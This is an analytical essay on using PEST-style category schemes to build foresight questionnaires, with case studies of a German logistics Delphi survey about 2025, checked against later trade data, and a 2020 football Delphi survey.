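# PEST analysis in foresight questionnaires: what political, economic, social and technological categories add and where they mislead

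## What PEST is and how it enters a questionnaire

PEST analysis sorts the outside influences on an organisation into four groups: political, economic, social and technological. Business schools teach it as an early step in strategic planning, often next to SWOT, a list of an organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Researchers in foresight, the study of how things may develop over years or decades, adopted the four headings to write and arrange questionnaires in which experts judge statements about the future. A fixed set of headings for sorting expected developments is called a category scheme. PEST is the best known of a family of such schemes that includes STEEP, PESTLE and several longer acronyms.

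An invented case shows what goes under each heading. A public university wants to know what sort of country it will be working in by 2040, and a small team drafts four statements for experts to judge:

- Political (governments, their policies and rules): In 2040, the country grants at most half as many long-stay visas as it did in 2025.
- Economic (growth, prices, jobs, trade): In 2040, the average household can buy less with its income than in 2025.
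- Social (population, education, habits, beliefs): In 2040, the number of people turning eighteen is a third lower than in 2025.
- Technological (research, inventions and their spread): In 2040, a cheap device lets two people with no common language talk at normal speed.

All four matter to a university and none of them mentions one. The team left universities out on purpose.

### The world outside the organisation

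PEST covers only the outermost layer of an organisation's surroundings. Fahey and Narayanan (1986) described three layers in *Macroenvironmental analysis for strategic management*. The task environment is the organisation's customers. The industry environment consists of every enterprise in the same line of business. The macroenvironment, the outermost layer, consists of the broad social, technological, economic, environmental and political conditions that everyone shares. *Environmental Scanning*, a chapter for American college planners, applies these layers to higher education. A university's students and the employers who hire them belong to its task environment. Public confidence in higher education belongs to the industry environment because it affects all universities. A national recession belongs to the macroenvironment and affects the university when the state government cuts its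 budget.

Textbooks divide the environment into slightly different layers. A strategy text from McGraw Hill distinguishes remote, industry and operating environments, and places creditors and the labour market in the operating environment. The University of Pittsburgh's *PEST Analysis* has only a macroenvironment and a microenvironment, with the firm's internal analysis on a separate branch. The names of the layers matter less than deciding which layer an item belongs to before choosing its heading. Student aid legislation, for example, is political in content, but the college planners' chapter treats it as an industry factor. A team that skips this step can fill its political heading with higher-education policy and mistakenly believe that it has covered politics.

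A change in one layer or under one heading can also cause changes in others. In Fahey and Narayanan's example, a war in the Middle East raises the price of oil, which helps cause a recession, which leads to budget cuts. The war is political, the oil price is economic, and the budget cuts are a political decision with an economic cause. This is a cross-category development, meaning that its causes or effects fall under more than one heading. PEST has a heading for each event but no place to record how one leads to the next, a problem that George Burt and colleagues later raised among other criticisms.

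### From a driver to a second-round answer

Planners use "driver", "event", "projection" and "wildcard" almost interchangeably, but a questionnaire needs to distinguish them. A driver is a force or trend that pushes change, such as growing public hostility to immigration. An event happens at a particular moment, such as parliament passing a cap on visas in 2031. A projection is a short statement about a future state of affairs, like the four above. The visa projection doesn't specify which driver or event produced the lower number. A wildcard is a development that people judge improbable but that would have a large effect, such as a war that closes the borders.

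A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, longer than any of these. Planners use it to test their plans rather than as a single forecast. The university's team might write one in which fewer young people and fewer visas leave half the lecture halls empty, then ask whether the building programme still makes sense.

Projections often go to experts through a Delphi survey, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. Anonymity keeps them from simply deferring to a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let them change their minds when someone else knows something they don't.

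The visa projection was first written as "Tougher immigration policy will damage universities." This version had no date, and "tougher" could mean anything from a higher fee to a ban. It also made two claims at once, so an expert who expected tougher policy but thought universities would cope had no way to answer. The word "damage" expressed a judgment that the experts were supposed to make themselves. The team therefore cut the second claim and chose a year and a threshold to produce the version in the list.

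Thirty experts receive the projection in the first round. Each estimates its probability in per cent, rates its impact on the university and its desirability from 1 to 5, and gives reasons in a sentence or two. One expert, a demographer, answers 20 per cent, impact 4, desirability 2. She writes that an ageing country will need foreign nurses and builders too badly to keep them out.

The organisers then work out the median, the answer with as many answers above it as below, which is 45 per cent. The middle half of the answers runs from 30 to 60. They send everybody these figures and the reasons, without names. The demographer finds two arguments she had not considered, that both large parties have already promised a cap and that the government could bring nurses in on short-stay permits, which the projection does not count. In the second round she moves to 35 per cent and keeps her other two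 ratings the same. The group's median ends at 42, with the middle half between 35 and 50.

The experts now agree more than they did, but that doesn't show that their estimates are more accurate. The demographer moved because of an argument, while a colleague who moved from 80 to 50 may have disliked standing alone, and the two changes look the same in a table of medians. Organisers may be able to tell them apart if they collect written reasons in the second round too.

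### Four jobs for the same headings

The demographer may have seen PEST only as the word "Political" at the top of a page. The headings had most of their effect before she opened the questionnaire. A survey team can use them for four purposes, and can choose any one without the others.

The PEST categories can prompt ideas. *Environmental Scanning* describes a workshop where participants go through the STEEP sectors (PEST's four plus the natural environment) and look for signs of change in each. University administrators left to themselves would probably talk about enrolment and funding, but the word "social" might lead one of them to look up birth figures. Prompting goes wrong when people write something down just to fill a space.

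A team can use the categories to check coverage once it has a list of projections. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recommends STEEP as a way to get "a comprehensive view of possible drivers of future change". The check is cruder than that phrase suggests, because it exposes empty headings but not gaps within a heading that looks full. If all six of the university team's technological projections concern teaching software, the list passes, although nobody has asked about energy or medicine.

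The PEST categories can determine how many questions each area gets. Such a rule is a category quota, even if nobody states it. A team that stops writing political projections at five because the other headings have five is following one. Quotas keep an energetic economist from filling the questionnaire with economic questions. But equal quotas make sense only if each area has about the same number of questions worth asking, and few teams check this. If the university's prospects depend mainly on politics, equal quotas push out good political projections and let in weak technological ones. If the final report then compares the average probability of the two groups, part of the difference will come from the weak projections added to fill the quota.

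Finally, the categories can organise the pages of the questionnaire and the report. In *Environmental Scanning* the planners end by summarising their material sector by sector, which makes it easy to look up. Readers of such a report will find the visa projection in one chapter and the falling number of eighteen-year-olds in another, though both bear on the problem of empty lecture halls.

PEST's success at one job is poor evidence that it will succeed at another. If students think of more developments with the headings than without them, that supports using PEST as a prompt, but it doesn't show whether five questions per heading is a sensible number. A team can also brainstorm with the headings and then remove them before the experts see anything. *ED QUEST*, by Mecca and Morrison, gave colleges a planning process that includes both a scanning taxonomy, which is a set of headings for filing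 what scanners find, and a Delphi questionnaire. The two are separate, so a college can use the taxonomy without printing its headings on the questionnaire.

### What Aguilar did in 1967

Most accounts of PEST credit it to Francis Aguilar, who taught at Harvard Business School. Young (2023), in *PESTEL and scanning*, does the same and cites page 11 of Aguilar's 1967 book, where he named economic, technological, political and social factors (hence the initials ETPS) as the external environment. This list falls well short of a method of analysis, and the rest of the book has a different focus.

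Aguilar's *Scanning the business environment* (1967), a revision of his Harvard thesis, is about how managers find things out. Conyers's 1989 thesis, *The use of external information by managers in larger industrial companies*, reports that Aguilar interviewed 137 managers from 41 companies, mostly chemical manufacturers, and asked them to recall particular occasions when they had used information from outside the company. He followed the interviews with case studies.

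Aguilar sorted what the managers told him into five areas rather than the four factors. Market tidings covered customers, competitors and prices. Technical tidings covered new products, costs, licences and patents. Acquisition leads were tips about companies to buy. Broad issues covered general conditions and government actions, and the last area held suppliers and everything else. Most of what PEST divides among its political, economic and social headings therefore fell under broad issues, to which the managers paid little attention. Market tidings came first for managers of every function, and their favourite source was a personal contact outside the company.

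Aguilar's advice concerned how hard to look. He distinguished four ways of scanning. In undirected viewing, a manager reads with no particular purpose. In conditioned viewing, the manager follows a known subject without actively searching. Informal search is a loose hunt for a specific piece of information, and formal search is a structured one. His rules for choosing among them depended on how important the issue was, how good the available information was, and how much time and staff the company could spare. Young also admires Aguilar's flow diagram of the scanning process, which has a feedback loop. In a separate piece from the same year, *Scanning some practical considerations for top management*, Aguilar discussed how senior managers could improve their scanning.

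Aguilar put the four words of PEST together, so the usual claim that he invented it is about half right. He used his evidence to describe managers' habits and to draw up a set of rules about effort. The exercise in which a group fills in four boxes appears to be other people's work.

His findings give a reason for such an exercise. The managers he met watched their markets and neglected the wider world, and later researchers whom Conyers reviews found much the same. Rhyne surveyed 89 large American companies in the 1980s and reported that they too thought information about the broad environment relatively unimportant. In Jain's 1984 study of American corporations, the economic environment mattered most and the social environment least. A "social" heading might help such managers consider what they would otherwise neglect, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

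The evidence for the next step is weaker. According to RapidBI's *History of PEST analysis*, a page by the consultant Mike Morrison, Arnold Brown rearranged Aguilar's letters into STEP for the Institute of Life Insurance, an American trade body. The letters also stood for "Strategic Trend Evaluation Process". If this account is right, STEP began as a way to organise the results of Brown's scanning.

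The Institute did have material to sort. Ronna Klingenberg, who directed its Trend Analysis Program, described the program to actuaries in the panel discussion *Futurism* (1979), by Kraegel, Anderson and colleagues. Volunteers from insurance companies each followed one of more than a hundred publications, from Harvard Business Review to Mother Jones, and wrote abstracts of articles that hinted at a shift in society. Every two months a committee searched the abstracts for patterns. Klingenberg mentioned neither Brown nor STEP, so her account does not confirm the story. She did say that a trend nobody could see in one abstract often appeared when the committee put two or three together. Filing by subject makes such trends harder to spot, because one abstract may be filed under economic and another under social.

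### The added letters

During the 1980s, writers on planning produced versions of the scheme that varied in the order and number of letters. RapidBI's Morrison finds no order of priority in any of them and calls it a mystery who added which letter. The purposes in the right-hand column below are therefore reconstructed from what each letter covers.

| Scheme | Headings beyond PEST's four | Gap that the addition fills |
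|---|---|---|
| STEEP, also STEPE | environmental | Climate, pollution and natural resources had no heading of their own |
| STEEPV | environmental, values | "Social" drew attention to population and lifestyles more than to what people care about |
| PESTLE, also PESTEL | legal, environmental | Laws already in force disappeared among questions about who will govern |
| STEEPLE | environmental, legal, ethical | A practice can be lawful and still turn the public against an organisation |

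Some definitions of plain PEST help show why these categories were added, since they fit extra subjects into the original four. Future Screening's *Environmental Scanning*, a glossary entry for planners, uses the single E for both economic and ecological influences, and the University of Pittsburgh's version places legal issues under political. The addition of values has a more philosophical history. In *A new framework for environmental scanning* (1999), the futurist Richard Slaughter argued that scanners had confined themselves to parts of the external world and largely overlooked the inner one. He wanted a broader frame, and adding a V to the acronym goes only a small way towards that.

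Adding a letter to PEST creates a category for topics that had none, but it helps much less with topics that already fit two. Libarynth, an online guide to futures methods, lists taxes under economic. The Blue Shield of California Foundation's *STEEP Human-Centered Design Tool*, a worksheet with the same five headings, lists taxation under political. Libarynth puts energy under technological, while the worksheet puts energy costs under economic. Neither is wrong, because a heading can refer to where a change comes from, what it consists of, or whom it affects, and neither scheme specifies which.

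A carbon tax shows how quickly extra headings make an item harder to place. It is political because a legislature passes it, legal because it is a statute, and economic because it raises the price of fuel. Its purpose is environmental, and opponents may raise the ethical objection that it is unfair to the poor. It therefore has two plausible places in PEST and five in STEEPLE. A scheme with n headings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of headings, and an item can be hard to place between the two headings in any pair. PEST has 6 pairs, STEEP 10, PESTLE 15 and STEEPLE 21. Not every pair causes trouble in practice, but new headings tend to be close in meaning to existing ones, as legal is to political.

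When a team uses equal quotas, the choice of acronym also changes how many projections each topic gets. If the questionnaire has 24 projections, each heading gets six under PEST and four under PESTLE, so politics and law together rise from six to eight while technology falls from six to four. *Horizon Scanning for Environmental Foresight* (Bengston, 2013), a review for the US Forest Service, describes another widely used scheme called DEGEST, which covers demography, economy, government, environment, society and culture, and technology. With equal quotas, its six headings would give eight projections to population and society together and only four to government. In both cases, the acronym changes the balance without anyone having decided that law or population deserves more questions.

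A team can reduce the confusion by writing down a rule for sorting projections, for example that each one goes under the heading where the change starts. Two people who follow the rule will usually agree, but the rule is a convention, and it puts some items in odd places. Bengston points out that the spread of the car led Americans to create protected wilderness areas to keep roads out, so under this rule the wilderness system would go under technology.

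Alternatively, an item can have several labels. In a template that Bengston reproduces from the futurists Gordon and Glenn, the category is one of eight fields recorded for each item, alongside its possible consequences and the actors involved, so the category does not have to convey everything about the item. The visa projection could be labelled political for its origin and economic and social for its effects. The team would then have to decide whether to count it once or three times when checking that the questionnaire is balanced.

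## A survey of German logistics executives about the year 2025

Nobody can check the university team's projections until 2040, but 2025, the target year of a real survey with much the same design, has already passed. Von der Gracht and Darkow, two researchers at a German business school, asked thirty senior people at German logistics companies, which move and store goods for other firms, what 2025 would look like (*Scenarios for the logistics services industry*, 2010). The answers predate the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, since *Zukunftsszenarien für die Logistikdienstleistung im Jahr 2025*, a German account of the same survey by Walter, von der Gracht and Schick, mentions a first publication in February 2008.

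The researchers wanted to know how the industry and its macroenvironment would change. For the macroenvironment they used PEST, widening "political" to "political-legal" and "social" to "socio-cultural". For the industry they used Michael Porter's 1979 five forces model, in which competition depends on the rivalry among existing firms, the threat of newcomers, the threat of substitute products, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. They put everything derived from Porter under a single heading, industrial structure, so the questionnaire had five headings.

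### From 605 suggestions to 41 projections

The projections drew on six sources. Five academics at a brainstorming session listed 189 events and factors that might shape logistics. Twenty-two futurists answered an e-mail asking for five keywords each, which gave 89 factors. Interviews with 20 consultants who specialise in trends and futures added 134, published material another 134, and a consultancy's database 59. These five sources produced 605 suggestions, counting any duplicates. The sixth source was a workshop at a logistics conference with 200 students, researchers and practitioners.

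The researchers wrote 38 projections from these suggestions, about one for every sixteen. Five experts checked the list for completeness and plausibility, and six others tested the finished questionnaire. Changes after the first round brought the total to 41.

Von der Gracht and Darkow introduced PEST late, after the academics had grouped their 189 items into ten broad topics, and they describe no session in which anybody used the four headings to look for ideas. They used PEST to structure the projections, and they printed the questionnaire in matching clusters so that the experts could follow it easily. PEST therefore served mainly to organise the survey, which is one of the four functions headings can have. The groups range from 6 to 12 projections, which suggests that the researchers followed no category quota.

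They did require each projection to be worded unambiguously, and they split any that contained a condition into two. Two of the technological projections look like the halves of such a split. Both start from innovations in transport, such as new vehicles and materials, so the technological category has two entries on one topic. One claims that these innovations have reduced the use of resources, and the other that they have helped the existing transport infrastructure recover.

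Four of the 41 projections concern documents, another repetition that is harder to notice because it is split between two headings. Paperless transport and same-day arrival of documents are listed under technological, while the decline of physical document logistics and customers' expectation that logistics companies will handle their documents are under industrial structure. Stefan Walter directed research on document logistics at the institute behind the survey, which may explain why so many projections cover the subject.

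The survey had a separate heading for the logistics industry, so it could have kept the political, economic, social and technological headings for the conditions that everyone shares, which form the outermost layer of Fahey and Narayanan's scheme. The economic projections more or less stick to those conditions. But seven of the ten technological projections name logistics, including those on biometric access controls and automated planning systems. An executive answering these ten would have thought hard about freight technology and very little about medicine or computing in general.

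The twelve industrial projections also cover Porter's forces unevenly. At least four describe what customers will want, but none is clearly about the bargaining power of suppliers, even though a logistics company depends on people who sell it fuel, vehicles and labour. The closest projection, a shortage of young and highly qualified staff, is in the socio-cultural category.

### Thirty executives and two rounds

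The researchers listed 72 board members and strategy heads at the 50 largest logistics companies in Germany. They scored each person on position, education, publications and similar signs of expertise, invited the highest scorer in each company, and went down the list when someone declined. Thirty people agreed, from 24 companies that accounted for 71 per cent of the top 50's turnover. Eleven sat on management boards and twelve headed strategy or corporate development. The other seven, mostly from marketing and innovation, had received the questionnaire from a colleague who thought them better suited to it. The thirty averaged 17.5 years in the industry, and all of them completed both rounds.

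The panel is strong in logistics expertise but narrow. Every member worked for a company that sells logistics services, so the survey included no customers, customs officials or trade economists.

The experts judged the probability, impact and desirability of each projection as in the university example, except that they marked desirability only as yes or no. In the first round, they also wrote reasons for their judgments, which yielded 1,039 usable arguments. In the second round, they could revise only the probabilities.

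The researchers counted respondents as agreeing on a projection when the interquartile range of their estimates (the width of the middle half) was 2 or less. The unit is presumably ten percentage points, so a projection could pass with a middle half running from 60 to 80 per cent. Under this rule, the visa projection in the university example would have failed in the first round, when the middle half ran from 30 to 60 per cent, and passed in the second, when it ran from 35 to 50.

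Nine projections reached agreement in the first round, and the researchers left them out of the second questionnaire. By the end, 25 of the 41 projections (61 per cent) had reached agreement. The estimates moved closer together on every projection that the experts judged twice. Their standard deviation, another measure of spread, fell most for paperless transport (by 27.9 per cent) and least for automated planning and control systems (by 4.5 per cent). Agreement was most common on developments the experts thought likely. Most agreed projections had average probabilities between 60 and 80 per cent, while those without agreement had averages between 40 and 60 per cent.

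Most of the 41 projections received an average probability of at least 50 per cent and an average impact of at least 3 out of 5. Von der Gracht and Darkow take this as a sign that they had chosen and worded the projections well. The impact ratings support that view, because trivial projections would have scored lower. But the probabilities could also mean that the questionnaire largely covers what the industry already expects and leaves little room for surprises.

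### The twelve "probable" projections

The researchers then based their scenario of the most probable future on 12 projections that respondents agreed on, each with a high average probability of at least 67 per cent.

| Heading | Projections | Of these, "probable" | What the probable ones expect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political-legal | 7 | 1 | The world's energy supply problem remains unsolved |
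| Economic | 6 | 3 | Global sourcing is common almost everywhere; a company's global networks decide how well it competes; many poorer countries have narrowed the gap to rich ones |
| Socio-cultural | 6 | 1 | Customers want convenience and speed, so logistics decides whether a company keeps them |
| Technological | 10 | 2 | Paperless transport is common; almost all documents arrive the same day |
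| Industrial structure | 12 | 5 | Demand for customised services has grown disproportionately; small specialists have merged into global networks; customers ask for consulting; digital document services have largely displaced physical ones; petrol stations and kiosks handle parcels |

Von der Gracht and Darkow find it interesting that the 12 projections cover all five groups, and they see a diverse mix. But a random draw of 12 from these 41 projections would include all five groups about 71 per cent of the time. The mix is also less diverse than it looks, since three of the 12 describe the move from paper to electronic documents.

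Half of the economic projections made the selection, compared with a fifth of the technological and a seventh of the political-legal ones. This doesn't show that politics is harder to predict than economics, because with only six or seven projections in a group, the wording of two or three is enough to create such a gap.

A more serious concern is that the experts' wishes may have influenced their forecasts. At least 80 per cent of the panel found ten of the twelve probable developments desirable, and 72.4 per cent welcomed the growing importance of global networks. Only the unsolved energy problem was unpopular, with 20.7 per cent in favour. Von der Gracht and Darkow remark that the probable future is largely desirable. The executives may have been right that their industry had good prospects, or they may have judged developments more likely because they liked them. The survey cannot distinguish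 between these explanations. Sorting the answers by PEST category does not help, because wishful answers can appear in any category.

### Sorting the projections again

Someone else might well sort the same 41 projections differently. The table lists other headings that would fit six of them.

| Projection for 2025 | Researchers' heading | Other headings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of protection against espionage, crime and terrorism have risen disproportionately in logistics | Socio-cultural | Economic, as a cost; political-legal, because fighting terrorism is a task of the state |
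| Producers sell to consumers online and displace wholesalers and retailers | Technological | Socio-cultural, as a shopping habit; industrial structure, because a whole layer of firms disappears |
| Customers' demands make logistics decisive for keeping them | Socio-cultural | Industrial structure, because customers' power is one of Porter's forces |
| Governments invest much less in transport infrastructure in real terms | Political-legal | Economic, as public spending |
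| Global standards reduce the cost of international transport | Economic | Political-legal, where the survey has a similar projection on harmonised laws; technological, because the standards cover data |
| Small logistics companies can hardly afford the necessary information technology alone | Technological | Economic, as investment; industrial structure, because it keeps small newcomers out |

Von der Gracht and Darkow give no sorting rule, but five of the six projections fit the headings they have if each is sorted by where the change starts. Only the global standards look misplaced, since governments or standards bodies would have to set them. Someone who sorted by effects would move most of the list.

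Reclassifying one projection can change a finding. The probable future draws on all five groups, but its only socio-cultural projection is the one about customers' demands. If that projection were moved to industrial structure, which already contains similar statements about customers, the probable future would draw on only four groups.

Using PEST rather than STEEP also makes the survey's coverage of politics look more complete than it is. Four of the seven political-legal projections concern energy supply, recycling, payment for the use of natural resources, and climate rules. STEEP would probably place these four under environmental, leaving only trade barriers, infrastructure spending and the harmonisation of laws under political-legal. Those three topics cover little of the politics that affects an industry whose ships pass through contested waters.

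The sorting also shaped how readers encountered the results. *The Future of Logistics* (von der Gracht, 2008), the thesis behind the paper, compares the five groups and then discusses each in its own section, so trade barriers and global sourcing appear in different sections.

Two researchers did check the contents of the analyses separately. Von der Gracht and Darkow do not report having two people sort the projections independently, and they give no figure for how far such people would agree. The test would have been cheap. Two people sort the 41 projections without consulting each other, and the researchers calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

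κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of projections that both people put in the same group, and p_e is the share they would match by chance. If both used the five groups in the same proportions as the published list, p_e would be about 0.22. Agreement on 31 of the 41 projections would then give a kappa of 0.69. A low kappa would have been a reason not to compare the groups at all, and the disagreements would have shown which projections were cross-category developments.

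### The projections in 2025 and 2026

The political-legal group's only projection about trade policy was that international trade barriers would be significantly lower in 2025 than in 2007. This was almost certainly wrong. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 governments had built up a record stock of import restrictions and similar measures, covering 21.3 per cent of world imports. This figure counts measures introduced since 2009, so it doesn't match the projection's 2007 baseline, and it doesn't subtract barriers that governments removed in the same years.

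Other evidence supports this. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* describes the average American tariff as high by postwar standards, even after falling from its April 2025 peak. In September 2026, The New Indian Express carried an agency report, *WTO warns of 'most serious and sustained' trade disruptions*, in which the WTO described the disruption to the trading system as the most sustained in living memory. The German company BLG Logistics lists protectionist tendencies among the logistics industry's risks in *Situation in the logistics sector*, part of its reporting on 2025.

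The panel deserves little blame for this, because lower trade barriers are not among the twelve probable projections. The executives either disagreed about lower barriers or thought them less likely than those twelve.

They did expect global sourcing, production and distribution to be common practice in almost all markets. Eleven comments argued that companies could not ignore the advantages of globalisation, and seven called the trend irreversible. The record mostly supports them. The World Bank's index of world trade volume, set at 100 in 2010, reaches 173 in 2026, partly based on forecasts, compared with 168 if the 2010 to 2024 trend had continued. In *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026), UNCTAD, the UN's trade body, expects trade to be worth about $41 trillion in 2026, more than $5 trillion above the previous year, though higher prices also raise that sum. Goods travelled a record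 3,045 miles on average in early 2025, according to DHL data cited in FreightWaves' *Tariffs can't stop trade*, although many people had predicted that companies would move their suppliers closer to home.

Some of the growth in 2025 was temporary, because American buyers hurried to import before tariffs rose (DHL, 2025). The projection was right about the direction of change, but these figures can't be used to determine whether global sourcing has become common practice in "almost all markets and value chains", because the projection has no threshold.

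Trade grew even though barriers rose. One reason is that the United States, where the largest tariff increases took place, received only 13 per cent of world imports in 2025, according to Air Freight News. The same report attributes 42 per cent of the growth in goods trade in the first three quarters of 2025 to products related to artificial intelligence. The executives' main arguments for global sourcing included nothing of this kind, so they were right partly for a reason they had not considered. They also had no way to assess the combination of higher barriers and more trade, because the questionnaire covered barriers and sourcing separately. In cross-impact analysis, respondents estimate how one development would change the probability of another.

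Paperless transport is harder to judge. The experts thought it probable, mainly because the technology already existed, an argument made in eleven comments. In three comments, experts expected legal and safety rules to stand in the way, and in two they mentioned emotional hurdles. BLG's reporting for 2025 describes digitalisation as continuing to expand and says logistics companies must increasingly adapt to it. That fits the expected direction but suggests the change is not complete. "Common practice" could mean half of all consignments or nearly all of them. Even on the same ship, a parcel can travel without paper while a container needs many documents. A projection such as "In 2025, at least 80 per cent of international consignments leaving Germany travel without a paper document" could have been scored.

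The executives agreed that 3D printing was unlikely to cause substantial structural change in logistics by 2025. The projection concerned small factories that would make many goods on the spot, which the researchers call fabbing. Their fuller description added that people would print simple goods at home, some manufacturers and retailers would become obsolete, and shipments of raw material for the printers would grow. The volume and distance of world trade have both reached new highs, which indirectly supports the experts' scepticism, since this probably would not have happened if local printing had replaced a large share of finished goods. These figures don't rule out large changes in particular products, such as spare parts.

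### Protectionism and a pandemic as wildcards

The political-legal heading was useful for checking coverage, because it showed that the survey included a projection about trade barriers. But the projection mentions only significantly lower barriers. If an expert gives it a probability of 40 per cent, the remaining 60 per cent covers both barriers that stay about the same and barriers that rise. An expert who expects no change and one who expects a trade war can therefore give the same answer.

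A heading can thus ensure that a questionnaire covers a topic, but not that it covers the range of outcomes within it. The researchers could have captured that range by asking the experts to divide 100 per cent among lower, similar and higher barriers. They could also have added a projection about higher barriers, though this would have lengthened a questionnaire that already had four items on documents.

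Higher barriers did come up in the experts' written comments, from which the researchers extracted eight wildcards after the second round. One was a "return of protectionism". The others were fabbing, terrorist attacks on logistics networks, a pandemic, very strict data protection, a worldwide failure of information systems, revolutionary transport technologies, and fully automated logistics. The researchers described fabbing, terrorism and the pandemic in detail, but only named protectionism.

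Walter and colleagues call these developments improbable, partly on the strength of the survey's results. For protectionism the survey has no such result, because nobody had estimated its probability. Even the wildcards with a related projection fit the label poorly. The experts gave fabbing only a medium impact. The researchers chose terrorism because the experts disagreed about security costs while rating both their probability and their impact rather high. (They cite this as projection 17, though security costs are number 16 in their list.)

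Trade policy was also missing from the survey's more extreme futures. Walter and colleagues describe eight of these, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether the energy problem is solved, whether labour or access to raw materials is the main factor in costs and location, and whether poorer countries have caught up or fallen further behind. The futures include energy wars, a water crisis and plans to mine an asteroid, but none of the eight depends on a government raising tariffs.

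Walter and colleagues suggest that expensive oil could slow globalisation by making distant suppliers less attractive. This idea is reasonable, and it has since been partly tested. The World Bank describes the disruption of oil supplies by the 2026 conflict in the Middle East as the largest on record, but still expects trade to grow by 4.6 per cent in 2026. However, a short disruption is weak evidence of what decades of costly oil would do.

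Others in the industry soon took protectionism more seriously. One of the five scenarios in DHL's study of logistics in 2050 was "Paralyzing protectionism", set off by economic hardship, according to the summary by DC Velocity (2012). The German executives had answered before the financial crisis provided an example of such hardship, and DHL's study came after it, so the difference between the two studies may be due more to timing than to method.

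No projection under any of the five headings concerned disease, although the socio-cultural heading could have included one. Several experts nevertheless mentioned a pandemic in the boxes for written reasons, while explaining their answers to other projections. The researchers grouped these remarks together, much as Klingenberg's committee did with its abstracts. The experts did not need unusual foresight to raise the topic, since SARS had disrupted Asia in 2002 and 2003 and bird flu was a worry at the time.

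Much of the description that followed proved accurate. In it, countries seal themselves off from dangerous regions, governments impose controls and quarantine, and supply chains break, especially those that deliver parts just in time for production. It also mentioned that some banks planned for large numbers of staff to work from home. Covid-19 brought all of this within the survey's horizon, and the World Bank records the sharpest annual fall in trade since 2009. The description overstated the disruption by predicting that trade and travel would stop, and it did not mention the strong rebound that followed.

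Readers of the probable scenario would still have learned nothing about a pandemic, because the wildcards were presented separately. The thirty experts had never rated how likely a pandemic was or how badly it would affect the industry, so an executive with a limited budget for emergency plans had no estimate to weigh against the twelve probable developments.

### No comparison without PEST

The survey can't show whether PEST deserves blame for the one-sided projection about trade or credit for the inclusion of trade, because no second team turned the same 605 suggestions into a questionnaire without PEST. The brainstorming might have put trade on the list anyway. PEST also has no rule for choosing "lower" over "higher". In the years before 2008, when globalisation seemed unstoppable, a team might have chosen the same word with any headings or none.

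The panel is another possible cause. Its thirty members sell global logistics and may be slow to imagine demand for it falling. A panel that included customs officials and factory owners might have added higher trade barriers to the second questionnaire, under the same headings. Von der Gracht and Darkow suggest comparing logistics companies' expectations with those of their customers.

*The future role of logistics for global wealth* (von der Gracht and Darkow, 2013) describes a later study by the same researchers, also about the year 2025. For that study, 216 people from business, academia and politics in 16 countries met at a conference, and the research focused on what logistics could contribute to people, planet and profit. The study cannot serve as the missing comparison because the participants, setting and question all changed along with the focus, and any of these changes could explain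 a difference in the results.

The twelve probable projections had average probabilities of 67 per cent or more. If those averages were perfectly calibrated, up to four of the twelve could be expected to fail. Even if every projection had a clear threshold, one or two failures would therefore be weak evidence of how well the experts forecast, and weaker evidence of whether the PEST headings were useful.

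A fair test of PEST would give two teams the same suggestions and deadline, but give the PEST categories to only one. Judges who didn't know which team had used PEST could then count the topics on each list and how many of the possible directions for each topic the list covered. A list with a full political heading would still score only one out of three on trade barriers if it included a projection that they would fall but none that they would rise or stay the same.

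## A football survey that rewrote the four categories

The pandemic that several logistics experts had mentioned in their comments stopped European football in March 2020. Clubs still had to pay their players, while income from tickets, sponsors and television was in doubt. In mid-March, five researchers, including Heiko von der Gracht from the logistics survey, started planning a Delphi survey to ask people in the industry what would happen next. It opened in mid-April. *Preparing for a Disruptive Future* (Beiderbeck, 2023) reports the results. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) explains how the researchers built the questionnaire and what they would do differently.

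### From PEST to REEST

The researchers chose PEST to cover a wide range of effects, but they soon changed its political heading. Leagues and associations write most of the rules that football clubs follow, so "political" became "regulatory" and PEST became REST. Beiderbeck and colleagues describe this as an extension of the political heading, but judging by the projections, it was closer to a replacement. The three regulatory projections concern a duty on clubs to keep their administration running in a disaster, a thinner calendar of international matches, and a salary cap for players. None covers how long governments would restrict crowds and travel, or whether they would rescue clubs, although football depended heavily on those decisions in April 2020.

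The change also shifted the survey's focus from the macroenvironment to what Fahey and Narayanan call the industry environment. All the projections are about football, which suits a survey about the future of football, but a club that wanted to know whether its supporters would still have jobs in 2022 would need a different survey.

The researchers sorted 78 ideas from two workshops under the four headings. In the second workshop, they discussed the framework with five industry experts new to the study. The discussions showed that money was the industry's most urgent concern and that clubs' income problems differed from their cost problems, so the researchers split the economic heading into revenue and cost, which turned REST into REEST.

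### What the five headings governed

The researchers then used the headings to choose their interviewees. They contacted 21 experts and interviewed 15, three for each heading. They spent about half of each hour-long interview on the main problems in the expert's area and on possible projections. The final questionnaire also had three projections for each heading, 15 in all. Because economics had been split into two headings, it got twice as many interviews and projections as it would have had under one.

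The researchers met 17 times between interviews to work on the wording and choose the answer scales. One of them attended every session and the other four took turns, so that someone always knew the history of a sentence and someone else could object to it. Looking back, they think fewer sessions would have been enough. They also call 15 interviews the upper limit and suggest five to eight for most surveys of this kind, though with five headings that would leave some areas depending on one person's view.

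Each projection came with two arguments for it and two against, and the experts had separate boxes for adding their own. The researchers hoped this would give the experts a common starting point and make them less likely to predict what they wanted to happen. Even so, in four of the seven projections with a percentage scale, experts who found the development more desirable also judged it significantly more probable. The link was strongest for remote training of players, with a correlation of 0.60. Nobody answered a version without the arguments, so it is unclear whether they weakened the link.

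The software showed projections one at a time in random order instead of grouping them by heading, so an expert could go from stadium attendance to a salary cap and then to eSports (competitive video gaming). The researchers wanted to stop early projections from getting more attention than late ones. The random order also made it harder for projections under the same heading to influence each other, though it could not change which projections had been chosen.

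### What splitting economics did to the balance

With equal quotas, splitting a heading changes the balance just as adding a letter to PEST does. If a scheme has n headings and the team splits one of them into m parts, the share of questions on that subject becomes

m / (n + m − 1)

and each of the other headings gets 1 / (n + m − 1). For REST, n is 4. Splitting economics in two raises its share from 25 to 40 per cent and cuts regulation, society and technology from 25 to 20 per cent each. A three-way split, say into revenue, cost and ownership, would have given economics half the questionnaire.

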